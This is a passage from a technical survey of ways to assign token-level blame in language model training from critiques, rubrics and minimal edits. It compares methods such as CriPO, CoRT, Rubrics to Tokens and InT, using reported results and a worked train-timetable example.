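The roles of quotes and reasons partly overlap. A critique with only the reasons keeps 64% to 78% of the localisation score, because a good explanation usually identifies the step it is about. On the mathematics problems, removing the quotes weakened correction almost as much as removing the reasons did.

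This is encouraging for critiques written by people, who seldom quote the response. Given "The conversion is wrong, because 95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes", a scoring pass should come close to locating the error. However, GPT-5.2's reasons were very specific and often restated the false claim in other words. The ablation did not include critiques as vague as "The conversion is wrong".

### Whether finding an error takes search

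Maniparambil and colleagues argue that locating an error is itself a reasoning problem, which would explain why a correct solution helps a scoring pass so little when a critic can use the same solution to find the error. Locating the error requires comparing the response with the solution and working out where the two diverge because of a mistake. A scoring pass only estimates the next token, and when a faulty derivation is already in front of it, the most likely next token is often the one that continues the derivation. A critic that writes can use many tokens to make the comparison and then state the result, which a later scoring pass only has to apply.

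Comparing the reference solution with GPT-5.2's critique is not enough to establish this. GPT-5.2 had no more information than the teacher, but it was a far stronger model, so it may have succeeded because it was better at mathematics.

A fairer test has the same model score in one case and write in the other. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, writing a critique first raised localisation from between +0.09 and +0.21 to between +0.40 and +0.54, which supports the argument. The correction scores are mixed, because on the logic puzzles the model got −0.41 from the bare reference and −0.01 from its own critique. For Qwen3-1.7B, writing first changed both scores only slightly. Search seems to help once a model is good enough at it.

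Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, cut solutions either before or after the first error and asked Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters whether the reasoning so far was correct. The models could see a worked solution and reason before answering. They flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the excerpts that contained an error, and judged both versions of a solution correctly in 6.5% to 13% of cases. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models flagged fewer errors with the worked solution than without it.

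Unlike Maniparambil's critics, these models were not told that the solution contained a mistake, which makes the task harder. The researchers also counted their unreadable answers as wrong. Even so, a direct question and room to reason were not enough to make small models search well for mistakes.

The worked solution still helped the same models when they continued from a point just after an error, raising their rate of reaching a valid solution from 48.5–66% to 74.5–88.5%. They may just have solved the problem again with the answer available. A model can therefore get past an error without identifying it, in which case its success doesn't show which part of the response to blame.

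Qiu and Agarwal also tested whether the teacher's probabilities could be used to choose better continuations from about 150 such points per model. They had the model choose between alternative continuations, with and without seeing the solution, and then completed the chosen ones. Seeing the solution raised the success rate from 57% to 63% for the smallest model. Of the other two models, one improved by about one percentage point and the other declined by about the same amount. This supports the claim that scoring reveals little of what the teacher could do by writing.

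A result for SDPO complicates the contrast between scoring and writing. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* examines the position in a response where the teacher disagrees most with the student. Letting the teacher write freely from there produced a correct solution in 13.3% of cases, compared with 9.9% when a single token was replaced with the teacher's choice and the student carried on. One scored token therefore provided most of the benefit, though the benefit was small. The token may have worked by sending the student in a new direction, without correcting the mistake at that position.

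Some errors may also take less search to find than others. Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, studied agents doing household, app and customer-service tasks. For each step that a judge had marked as an error, they measured how much adding extra context lowered the probability of the agent's tokens. They subtracted the average drop at the same step number in other attempts at the task. The more useful contexts, such as records of successful runs, lowered the probability of tokens in error steps more than in comparable steps, although most of these contexts did not comment on the attempt. In a sequence of distinct actions, a departure from a successful run may be clear enough for a scoring pass to detect.

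The method was unreliable even there. For one model on the customer-service tasks, several kinds of successful record lowered the probability of the marked errors less than that of the comparison steps. A large shift in predictions did not guarantee good training material either. Showing a model its own failed attempts changed its predictions more than showing it successful ones, but the failures made much worse training material.

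The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original argument made. In long chains of reasoning, token probabilities at the error usually change when the scoring pass includes a good critique, but rarely when it includes a correct solution instead. Whether the model could write that critique itself depends mostly on how capable it is.

### Where the rest of the signal goes

Much of the signal from a reference solution falls on style rather than on errors. *RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) divided the tokens of mathematics solutions into task tokens, such as numbers and operators, and style tokens, such as "Wait", "Therefore" and paragraph breaks. With a correct solution in the context, the average size of the log-ratio was 0.263 on style tokens and 0.083 on task tokens. A finished solution in the context makes shorter and more confident prose more probable, so the log-ratio reflects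 how the student writes as well as what the student claims.

To reduce this effect, Pan and colleagues score each response with a correct solution in view and again with a wrong one, both presented as correct in exactly the same format. Their signal is the difference between the two:

$$e_t = \log P(y_t \mid x, \text{correct solution}, y_{<t}) - \log P(y_t \mid x, \text{wrong solution}, y_{<t})$$

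If both solutions make "Therefore" more likely by the same amount, the two changes cancel, leaving the numbers on which the solutions differ. The wrong solution comes from another rollout of the model. The method skips any problem on which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, so it cannot assign blame on problems that the model never solves.

Some style words serve a purpose. "Wait", for example, can start a correction, so making it less likely may do harm. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found that a teacher with privileged context penalises such words just as the student begins to correct itself. After training, the models verified and backtracked less.

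A critique, by contrast, makes the teacher more likely to interrupt just after an error. Maniparambil and colleagues counted how often the teacher's most likely next token became a word like "Wait", "But" or "However". On logic puzzles, with a critique in view, this happened at 23.9% of the tokens they examined after errors and 7.7% of those after sound sentences. With the reference solution in view, the figure was 4.9% in both places. The signal may appear after the faulty sentence because the teacher can only object to an error already in the text by interrupting it.

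The size of the change also depends on a token's position. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen3 teacher six versions of each reference, from a bare answer to a full chain of thought. With every version, the first quarter of the text they scored accounted for more than a quarter of the KL divergence. A method that simply blamed the tokens with the largest change would therefore blame openings too often.

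Some of the signal rewards words that would suit almost any question. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, show a programming response in which "import" and "To solve this problem efficiently" score about as well as the choice of algorithm. They explain this with Bayes' rule. If the model's predictions with and without feedback z come from one consistent set of beliefs, then

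$$\log \frac{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, z)}{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \log \frac{P(z \mid x, y_{\le t})}{P(z \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The log-ratio then measures how much a token makes the feedback easier to predict. If the feedback is a correct answer, a competent-looking opening may raise its probability as much as a good idea does. The remedy is to score the same response and feedback again under a different question and subtract part of the result. Generic words remain likely under the other question, so they lose their credit. In the example, "median" belonged to the wrong algorithm and received a negative score after this subtraction.

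A critique of "25" is more likely to follow a response containing "25" than one containing "35". The equation therefore implies that a model with consistent beliefs should find "25" more likely after reading the critique. The log-ratio turns negative only if the model treats the critique as advice for a new attempt. SDPO's prompt encourages this by presenting the feedback as a comment on an "unsuccessful earlier attempt" and asking for a correct solution. A prompt that presents the critique as a comment on the text being scored could reverse the sign, so this wording is worth checking carefully.

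Very large changes deserve suspicion too. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (Du, Xie et al., 2026) reports that 3.08% of the tokens in a set of mathematics solutions accounted for 51.78% of the total size of the log-ratios. The researchers gave the teacher a private outline of the solution and let it continue from the tokens with the largest values. Within 16 tokens, they counted 507 explicit mentions of the outline and 64 phrases that signalled a correction, such as "Wait—not necessarily." The teacher's probabilities often differed from the student's because the teacher was likely to mention an outline that the student could not see.

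A bias towards the supplied solution causes a similar problem. Qiu and Agarwal cite August 2026 work by Harne and colleagues in which the teacher's predictions moved towards the solution it had been given and away from correctness in general. A student could then be penalised for solving the problem by another valid method.

A model can improve despite these effects, which makes them easy to miss. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026), most of the benefit of training with a reference solution remained when the teacher saw the solution to a different problem, and even when it saw the same unrelated example every time. That example can't locate a mistake in the student's work, so improvement after training isn't evidence that the blame fell on errors.

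Feedback that follows the response closely seems to reduce the problem. Gensyn's *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* reports that step-by-step comments on the student's reasoning kept the signal on the reasoning and away from stylistic tokens. When Maniparambil and colleagues trained on their scores, they kept only the negative log-ratios, and only those within the sentence the critique quoted and the 50 tokens after it. Their method therefore still needs a quote to select the region in which the scoring pass assigns blame to each token.

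## Finding the words behind a single criterion

Many critiques arrive as a marking scheme, or rubric. This is a list of criteria, each with a verdict of met or unmet and usually a number of points. A rubric for the train response might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Words it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converts 95 minutes correctly | 3 | unmet | "1 hour 25 minutes" |
| Reaches the right conclusion | 3 | unmet | "in time" |
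| Counts the walk | 1 | met | "After the walk", "15:55" |
| Mentions possible delays | 1 | unmet | none |

A judge supplies a verdict on each criterion, and a method for span-level blame has to find the words behind each verdict. This is easier with a list of criteria than with a paragraph of criticism, because the method can take one criterion at a time and each verdict indicates whether to discourage or protect the words.

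### What adding up the points loses

Training usually discards this separation. A program adds up the points for the criteria a rollout meets, and GRPO turns the total into one advantage for every token in the rollout. *CriPO* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of four rollouts to show what can go wrong. For each criterion, the bottom row of the table gives the sum of the advantages of the rollouts that meet it.

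| Rollout | C1 (3 points) | C2 (3 points) | C3 (1 point) | C4 (1 point) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | met | met | – | – | 6 | +1.61 |
| 2 | met | – | met | – | 4 | −0.23 |
| 3 | – | met | met | – | 4 | −0.23 |
| 4 | met | – | – | – | 3 | −1.15 |
| Sum where met | +0.23 | +1.38 | −0.46 | none | | |

Only rollouts 2 and 3 meet C3. Each also misses a three-point criterion, so both score below average, and training makes everything in them less likely, including whatever they did to meet C3. Xia and colleagues call C3 a suppressed criterion. Formally, at least one rollout meets it, and the advantages of the rollouts that do either sum to less than zero, or sum to exactly zero when no more than half the group meets it. (No rollout meets C4, and CriPO has a separate remedy for such missing content.)

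A stricter reward, given only for meeting every criterion, would not help, because all four rollouts would get zero.

When Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, over 25% of the samples had at least one suppressed criterion throughout training. Across two model sizes, the rate was 25.3–29.9% in medicine but 5.7–8.1% in science. When three judges marked the same responses to 64 medical questions, they found rates of 25%, 31% and 34%.

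Suppression in one group does not always do lasting harm, because a criterion outweighed by chance in one group may not be outweighed in the next. The harm persists if meeting the criterion tends to lower the score on other criteria. This is likely with brevity, since short answers probably miss more of the criteria about content, and about a quarter of the suppressed criteria that Xia and colleagues catalogued concerned conciseness. In that case the rubric's criteria conflict, and its writers may have intended the low weight on brevity.

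The loss is clearer in the train example if the other three rollouts convert 95 minutes correctly but forget the walk, so they also conclude "in time". They earn 3 points each and the train response earns 1, which gives them advantages of +0.58 and the train response −1.73. Training then penalizes the only response that counts the walk and reinforces the three that ignore it.

### Giving each criterion its own marks

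The most literal remedy is to train a model to fill in the last column of the rubric. *Rubrics to Tokens* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier that reads a response and one criterion and gives each token a relevance score between 0 and 1. A program leaves the scores positive if the response meets the criterion and makes them negative if it does not. It then rescales the scores within the response, averages them over the criteria, and adds half the result to the ordinary advantage. In the train response, "25" would get a negative score for the conversion criterion, and "After the walk" would get a positive score for the walk criterion.

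The examples in *Rubrics to Tokens* show which criteria suit this treatment. When a response breaks a ban on the word "ride", the relevance peaks at "ride" and its neighbours. If the whole response has to be in capitals, every token is relevant, and the rescaling removes any difference between them. One response should have begun "My Answer:" but began "Answer:", and the relevance collapsed across the whole text because the missing "My" had no token to mark.

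On average, the method raised the share of prompts with every criterion met by 2.5 percentage points over the strongest reinforcement learning baselines. The location of the weights mattered, since accuracy on IFEval, a test of instruction following, was 70.4% with random token weights, 83.0% with equal weights and 85.2% with the classifier's weights. The gain did not carry over to a model with 1.5 billion parameters that Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following*. With the method, that model averaged 37.7 over seven benchmarks, compared with 41.7 for GRPO with a reward equal to the share of criteria met.

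### Asking the model to break the criterion

CriPO needs no classifier. It finds the words behind a suppressed criterion by asking what the model would change in order to stop meeting it:

1. Take a rollout with a negative advantage that meets a suppressed criterion.
2. Give the model the question, the rollout and the criterion, with an instruction to revise the rollout by changing or deleting whatever satisfies the criterion.
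3. Instead of letting the model write the revision, run a scoring pass over the original rollout with this instruction in view.
4. Select the tokens whose probability is below 0.1, up to a limit of the ten lowest. Leave rollouts of more than 2,048 tokens alone.
5. If a rollout with a positive advantage also meets the criterion, mask the selected tokens by setting their advantage to 0. Otherwise, flip it to +0.1.

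If a rollout meets several suppressed criteria, one instruction covers them all. Masking requires a positive rollout for each criterion. Affected samples averaged 1.0 to 1.3 suppressed criteria, so the selected tokens usually belong to one criterion.

This is simpler than the log-ratio, which compares two scoring passes. A single pass is enough because the original rollout is in the prompt, and a model asked to revise a text mostly copies it. Most tokens therefore have a probability close to 1, and a small group have one close to 0.

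For the train response, the instruction would be to revise it so that it no longer counts the walk. The pass might give these probabilities, which are illustrative:

| Token | Probability under the instruction | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "25" | 0.95 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| "15:35" | 0.97 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| "After" | 0.02 | −1.73 | +0.10 |
| "walk" | 0.70 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
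| "15:55" | 0.06 | −1.73 | +0.10 |
| "in" (of "in time") | 0.90 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

No other rollout counts the walk, so the two selected tokens get +0.1. Selecting "After" makes sense because a revision without the walk would not start that sentence. But "walk" keeps its penalty because it is a natural continuation once "After the" is already written. "15:55" gets a small reward even though it is false. The response reached that time by counting the walk but made an error in the conversion, so the same token is evidence that one criterion was met and another was not.

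The real selections have similar gaps. Of 8,497 tokens that Xia and colleagues examined, 44.3% were punctuation, line breaks and other formatting, 21.5% carried medical or other content, and 15.4% were function words such as "the" and "of". They suggest that formatting tokens help preserve the extent of a relevant passage. This is plausible, because a model that deletes a passage departs from the text where the passage begins. The selected tokens therefore often mark an edge of the relevant passage and leave its content unprotected.

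An appendix gives examples of CriPO succeeding and failing. One question asked for a minor criterion for diagnosing rheumatic fever. The response listed several, including "Fever", which is correct, and subcutaneous nodules, which are a major criterion. CriPO selected "Fever" and the word "Other" that introduced the list. The method is meant to protect a correct item like this in a partly wrong answer. In another success, it selected the digit "3" in "35-year-old" for a criterion about the patient's age.

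For a different patient, CriPO selected "are" for a criterion about age, in a sentence explaining that two conditions are ear infections. Another criterion required the response not to name a particular immune deficiency. The response met it by naming a different one, and CriPO selected nothing. The researchers acknowledge that the selected tokens "do not always faithfully represent the criterion". About a sixth of the suppressed criteria they catalogued require the response to avoid something, so the second failure is probably common.

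CriPO raised the average over five medical and science benchmarks from GRPO's 61.2 to 64.1 with Qwen3-1.7B, and from 69.1 to 72.4 with Qwen3-4B. Most of this came from its treatment of criteria that no rollout met. In an ablation with a different judge, correcting the advantages for suppressed criteria added only 0.6 and 1.5 points. A further test, with Qwen3-4B on two medical benchmarks, varied the correction itself:

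| Correction | RaR-Medicine | HealthBench | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 64.2 | 830 tokens |
| Random tokens | 61.6 | 65.1 | 960 |
| Selected tokens, always flipped | 62.0 | 65.9 | 970 |
| Selected tokens, always masked | 62.6 | 66.4 | 1,100 |
| Selected tokens, masked or flipped | 63.1 | 65.6 | 1,290 |

Selected tokens beat random ones in every version, so location seems to matter. But random tokens produced about two thirds of the full method's gain on HealthBench, and the rule for choosing between masking and flipping made no consistent difference. Responses also grew by more than half. Xia and colleagues attribute the growth to richer content, but a longer response also has more chances to meet a criterion.

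The correction reduced suppression only slightly, with the share of medical test questions that had a suppressed criterion falling from 25.1% to 22.7%. The researchers also warn that a wrong verdict from the judge, or a poor rubric, can send the correction to the wrong place.

### Rereading with and without the criteria

Another way to find the relevant words is to remove the criteria from the prompt and see which tokens depended on them. This suits criteria that the user stated in the request, such as "count the walk". *CoRT* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) scores each response twice, once under the original prompt and once under a matching prompt without the criteria. If a token is much more likely under the original prompt, the criteria presumably influenced it. The method converts the log-ratio of each token's two probabilities into a weight, keeps the weights within bounds, normalises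 them over the response, and uses them to divide the response's advantage among its tokens.

CoRT beat ordinary GRPO in the vast majority of matched comparisons, by an average of 4.4 percentage points. It needs one extra scoring pass per response but no trained classifier, and it was competitive with methods that train one.

CoRT's weights measure how much each token depends on the criteria, and the method uses this dependence as a proxy for where credit belongs. The weights do not distinguish a met criterion from an unmet one. If the user had asked the model to count the walk, "After" would depend strongly on that request. If the weights rise with dependence, that token would take a larger share of the response's −1.73, and CoRT would penalise the walk more than GRPO does. CoRT can therefore improve training on average without fixing the suppression of particular criteria.

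Sensitivity to extra context can also be a reason to give a token less credit. In mathematics, *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* found, much as Pan and colleagues did, that information about the outcome often affects interchangeable surface wording most. Its method gives the most sensitive tokens less credit, the opposite of what CoRT appears to do, and also improves on GRPO. The two results are compatible if wording that is sensitive to an instruction tends to matter, while wording that is sensitive to a known answer is often only stylistic.

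*Using Experience Twice* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies paired rereading to agents that do household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld) or buy products from a simulated shop (WebShop). The model reads eight of its own attempts at a task, without seeing their rewards, and writes four alternative sets of five to eight criteria. One criterion for a shopping task was to verify that the price is below $30 before buying. A separate model scores every attempt on every criterion, and the method keeps the set whose average scores best match the ranking of the attempts by reward.

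The model then rereads each attempt with and without that set in view. If Δ is a token's log-ratio, its new advantage is

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{GRPO}} + 0.01\,\Delta_{i,t}$$

This correction is small. A log-ratio of −2.5, about what "25" received from an explicit critique earlier, lowers the advantage by 0.025. The correction can reverse the advantage's sign only where the original advantage is already close to zero. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, there is no ranking to use for choosing a set of criteria.

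| Task and measure | Model | GRPO | With paired rereading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld success | Qwen3-1.7B | 53.9% | 66.0% |
| ALFWorld success | Qwen3-4B | 74.1% | 77.4% |
| WebShop success | Qwen3-1.7B | 55.4% | 63.0% |
| WebShop success | Qwen3-4B | 66.2% | 77.1% |

The gains are large for such a small correction. Choosing the set of criteria at random still brought WebShop success to 59.6% and 69.9%, so part of the benefit does not depend on finding the best set. With the smaller model, even a coefficient of 0.001 beat GRPO, so it matters how much two runs differ by chance. No ablation shuffled the corrections among tokens or used criteria from an unrelated task, so the results don't show that the gain comes from blaming the right words.

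Wu and colleagues note that matching criteria to final rewards favours criteria that separate good attempts from bad ones, which are not necessarily the best for assigning credit within an attempt. They also state that the log-ratio "does not establish token correctness".

### What each comparison holds fixed

All these rereadings keep the response's tokens fixed, but they differ in what else they keep the same. Zheng and colleagues use the strictest comparison, in which a teacher model scores the response with all the criteria in the prompt and then again with one removed.

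| Method | What changes in the prompt | What stays in the prompt | What a large change suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriPO | an instruction to break the suppressed criteria the response meets | the question and the original response | a revision would alter this token |
| CoRT | all criteria, present or absent | the question | the token depends on the criteria as a whole |
| Wu and colleagues | a set of 5–8 criteria, present or absent | the task and the history so far | the token fits or conflicts with the set |
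| Zheng and colleagues | one criterion, present or absent | the question and every other criterion | the token depends on that criterion |

CriPO's row is slightly different, because it compares one probability with a fixed threshold instead of with a second reading.

Removing one criterion at a time can locate the words tied to each criterion quite precisely. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a response had to include the phrase "Hardware Components" and use a numbered list. Removing the keyword criterion lowered the log-probability of "Hardware" by 11.25, and removing the list criterion lowered the log-probability of the first "1" by 16.54. Removing all the criteria together highlighted words such as "or" and "essential" and full stops instead. Over 15,450 examples with five to ten criteria each, the sum of the changes from removing each criterion separately and the change from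 removing them all at once had opposite signs on 31.9% of tokens.

The effect on training was much smaller. A student trained with one-at-a-time removal averaged 51.4 over seven benchmarks, compared with 50.5 when the method removed all criteria together. Comparing each criterion alone with no criteria gave 48.7, probably because the effect of one requirement depends on which others are present. The method adds the separate changes together before training, so these scores do not measure the effect of keeping a separate verdict and sign for each criterion.

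With eight criteria, finding the words behind each one takes nine scoring passes by the teacher, while removing all the criteria at once takes two. The method also requires criteria that a program can cut cleanly out of the prompt.

Removing one criterion at a time can also miss words that two criteria both call for. Suppose a user asks the model both to count the walk and to give the time at the end of it. The probability of "After" is 0.02 with neither request and 0.40 with one or both. Removing either request alone leaves the probability at 0.40, so each request gets a log-ratio of 0. Removing both gives ln(0.40/0.02), or about 3.0.

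Rubrics often contain overlapping items, so a token can score low for every criterion and still be relevant to some of them, just as no single vote was decisive in the 11–0 election. Adding one reading with no criteria would reveal many such cases, because the token would change sharply even though removing any single criterion had not affected it.

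## Rewriting the response and comparing the two versions

The third way to turn a critique into span-level blame is to fix the response first. A person or a model revises it to address the critique, changing as little as possible. A program then compares the two versions and assigns blame to the words that the reviser deleted or replaced.

With this approach, nobody has to copy the faulty text exactly, and the reviser can be a commercial model that returns only text. Unlike a quote, the revision also supplies the words that should have been there. Translation researchers have long collected data this way. For *MLQE-PE* (2020), human editors corrected machine translations, and every word they deleted or replaced was tagged "BAD".

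### Aligning the two versions

Suppose a reviser turns the train response into "95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, so the train arrives at 15:45. After the walk you are there at 16:05, too late." To find the changes, a program has to work out which words in the two versions correspond. Programs usually do this using the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

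Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i tokens of the original, a, and the first j tokens of the revision, b. Turning i tokens into nothing takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i, and likewise D(0, j) = j. For the rest,

$$D(i,j) = \min\{\,D(i-1,j)+1,\;\; D(i,j-1)+1,\;\; D(i-1,j-1)+[a_i \neq b_j]\,\}$$

The three options are to delete a token of the original, to insert a token of the revision, or to pair the two. The bracket is 0 if the paired tokens are the same and 1 if they differ. For the words of the conversion, with the original down the side and the revision along the top, the distances are:

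| | (start) | 1 | hour | 35 | minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| hour | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| minutes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The bottom right cell holds the total distance, 1. To recover the edit, the program traces a path from that cell back to the top left, moving each time to the cell that produced the current number. Here the path is diagonal, and the only step that adds to the distance pairs "25" with "35". For the whole response, the distance is 5 if we count each word or clock time as one token and ignore punctuation. The program marks "25", "15:35", "15:55", "in" and "time" as blamed, and the other 18 tokens as not blamed.

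Some programs instead find the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, and assign blame to every original token outside it. This gives the same result for the train response, but the two methods can differ when an editor moves words.

*The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) describes a machine translation that read "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal." An editor changed it to "On 20 August, the Serbian troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians." The labels derived from this edit marked every word as an error. When annotators marked the errors directly, most marked only "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal".

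Edit distance has no operation for moving a phrase. If punctuation is counted, keeping "Serbian troops" and "pursuing" and changing the rest takes 12 edits. Replacing every word and keeping only the full stop also takes 12, so a program may choose either alignment. The longest common subsequence would keep those three words.

### What a complete repair blames

Comparing the two versions of the train response assigns blame to four items, although only "25" is a new mistake and the other three follow from it. The comparison finds the words that must change, so it treats a correct addition the same as the wrong conversion. A better alignment would not help, because the two texts don't show which change made the others necessary.

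The instructions to the reviser can separate them. If we leave out the critic's complaint about delays, three kinds of repair give three answers:

| What the reviser repairs | Words blamed | What they represent |
|---|---|---|
| everything that is false | "25", "15:35", "15:55", "in time" | the words that must change |
| only what the critique mentions | "25", "in time" | the words the critic refers to |
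| only the first mistake | "25" | the place where the fault begins |

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) includes a prompt for the second kind. If the critic calls something false, the model may fix only that piece of information. It must leave everything else unchanged unless the critic explicitly orders otherwise, and check its edits against the critique before responding. Under these rules, the false times in the train response would remain. The rewrite would be a poor response to train on, but the edits would show quite precisely what the critic meant.

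### Training on complete repairs

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Imitation*, were early to train on such differences. ChatGPT classified what was wrong with a weak response, for example a lack of detail or an inaccuracy, and then revised it as little as possible with a better response as a guide. For an original response ŷ and a revision ỹ to a prompt x, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \tilde r_t \log \pi(\tilde y_t \mid x, \tilde y_{<t}) + \sum_t \hat r_t \log \pi(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t})$$

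In the revision, the first weight is α for tokens the reviser added or substituted and γ for the rest. In the original response, the second weight is β for tokens the reviser deleted or replaced and 0 for the rest.

Rewarding the replacements is safer than penalising the words they replaced, because the penalty can fall on correct arithmetic that inherited an earlier error. The reward makes "15:45" more likely after "1 hour 35 minutes", which is correct, while the penalty makes "15:35" less likely after "1 hour 25 minutes", even though that sum is also correct.

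Guo and colleagues report a gain of 3.2 points over the model they started from and 1.8 over PPO. But *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used their method as a baseline on question answering and found that it lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 58.9 to 54.9.

Chen and colleagues' own method trains a separate rewriting model on examples from Claude 2. The rewriter takes the question, a reference solution and the response, finds the first wrong step, and corrects the solution from there with as few edits as possible. The method assigns blame using the probability P that the rewriter gives to each token of the original response. As in CriPO, a low probability marks a token that the rewriter would replace. In a wrong solution, a token's reward is P − 0.5, limited to between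 −0.1 and 0. If P for "25" is 0.05, the reward is −0.1, and any token with P above 0.5 gets 0.

A second part of the loss trains the model to imitate the rewritten solution, using the text comparison to put extra weight on the changed words. With a 13-billion-parameter model, the full method averaged 68.6 on question answering and 44.3 on mathematics, compared with 64.6 and 40.9 for ordinary PPO.

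The imitation seems to have mattered much more than the token rewards. Removing token-level supervision lowered three of four test scores by 0.6 to 0.7 points and raised the fourth by 0.2. Removing the imitation cut accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 58% to 7%.

People can also write the corrections. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had annotators correct false statements in a model's descriptions of images. They collected corrections for 1,400 prompts, and the responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. The annotators changed only the false segments, so the two versions differed little in style and the model had fewer irrelevant differences to learn from.

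The researchers trained on these pairs with a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens equally. The variant uses

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{unchanged}} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{\text{changed}} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big]$$

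with γ = 5 and N equal to the number of unchanged tokens plus five times the number of changed ones. In the train response, the five changed tokens would have 25/43 of the weight, or 58%, instead of 22%.

In a test of 146 responses, 65.1% contained a false statement without the corrections, 57.5% with ordinary DPO on them, and 55.5% with the extra weight. Most of the benefit came from having corrected pairs, since adding the extra weight made a difference of only about three responses.

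In ordinary DPO, the words before the first edit have the same context in both versions, so their contributions cancel. The contributions of later shared words do not, because one copy of "so the train arrives at" follows "25" and the other follows "35". *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024) warns that with nearly identical summaries, DPO rewards many tokens in one version and penalises the same tokens in the other. It therefore also tries the method from *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (2023), which aligns the versions first and treats shared and changed tokens separately.

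### Repairing only the first mistake

Two methods from 2026 deal with inherited errors by stopping the reviser after the first repair. *InT* (Yang, Bai et al., 2026) has a model compare its own wrong solution with a reference solution, list the steps that may be wrong, and write a replacement for the first one. The model then continues from the replacement, so nobody has to edit the later steps. For the train response, the replacement would be "95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes", and the false times would never enter the comparison.

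The test used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 334 competition problems that the model had failed in all 128 earlier attempts. With 32 further attempts per problem, the model solved 29 problems when it continued from its original wrong step and 80 when it continued from the replacement. Resampling from just before the wrong step solved only 31, so deleting the step was not enough. When the model wrote the replacements without the reference solution, it solved 47.

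The model first learns to imitate the text before the mistake and the replacement step, but not the continuation. It then goes through ordinary reinforcement learning. Its average over four test sets was 34.9, compared with 32.0 for reinforcement learning alone and 28.7 when the model first trained on complete rewrites of its solutions. (The paper's own average for the method, 33.7, also counts the training problems.) Imitating the continuation as well reduced the number of training problems the model solved before reinforcement learning from 202 to 111 out of 235.

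In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeat the repair as needed, for up to ten rounds. They study instructions about how a model should reason, such as using only capitals or avoiding commas. In each round, an editor, either a script or GPT-5, finds the first remaining violation and replaces a few tokens, and the model continues from there. The edited spans average fewer than two tokens. They train the model only on these tokens, with a penalty that keeps its predictions on the rest close to those of the original model.

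The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B, in per cent. The mathematics test checks whether training damaged an unrelated skill.

| Training | Follows trained instructions | Follows new kinds of instruction | Olympiad mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| imitating whole edited responses | 40 | 5 | 61 |
| imitating whole responses by GPT-5 | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| GRPO | 64 | 30 | 60 |
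| edited tokens only, fixed set of edits | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| edited tokens only, new edits during training | 97 | 34 | 59 |

The comparison between 40% and 87% is the most informative because both methods used the same edited responses and differed mainly in which tokens the model learned from. The penalty on the remaining text explains little of the gap, since the score without it was still 85%. This is strong evidence that concentrating training on the edited words can help. But a forbidden comma is much easier to locate than a mistake in an argument, and Yakovleva and colleagues leave substantive reasoning errors mostly to future work.

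Revisions can also improve training without a word-by-word comparison. In *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model that has failed every attempt at a problem tries again with written feedback, and training compares whole responses. MulFeRL averaged 46.3 over eight benchmarks, against 39.6 for GRPO.

### When the edits mislead

Revisers often change more than the critique requires. *RL4F* (Akyürek et al., 2023) includes a story summary in which Michael is thinking about his family and has been betrayed by "his father Bill". The critique is only that Bill wasn't Michael's father. The corrected summary changes "father" to "friend" but also "family" to "marriage", so comparing the two summaries would assign blame to both words.

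In Fomicheva and colleagues' data, labels derived from edits blamed more words than direct marking of the same translations did, with 26% versus 18% for Estonian and 22% versus 13% for Romanian. Part of the difference arises because they counted a directly marked word only if most annotators had marked it. Correcting one error can also require changes to several related words, as in the train response.

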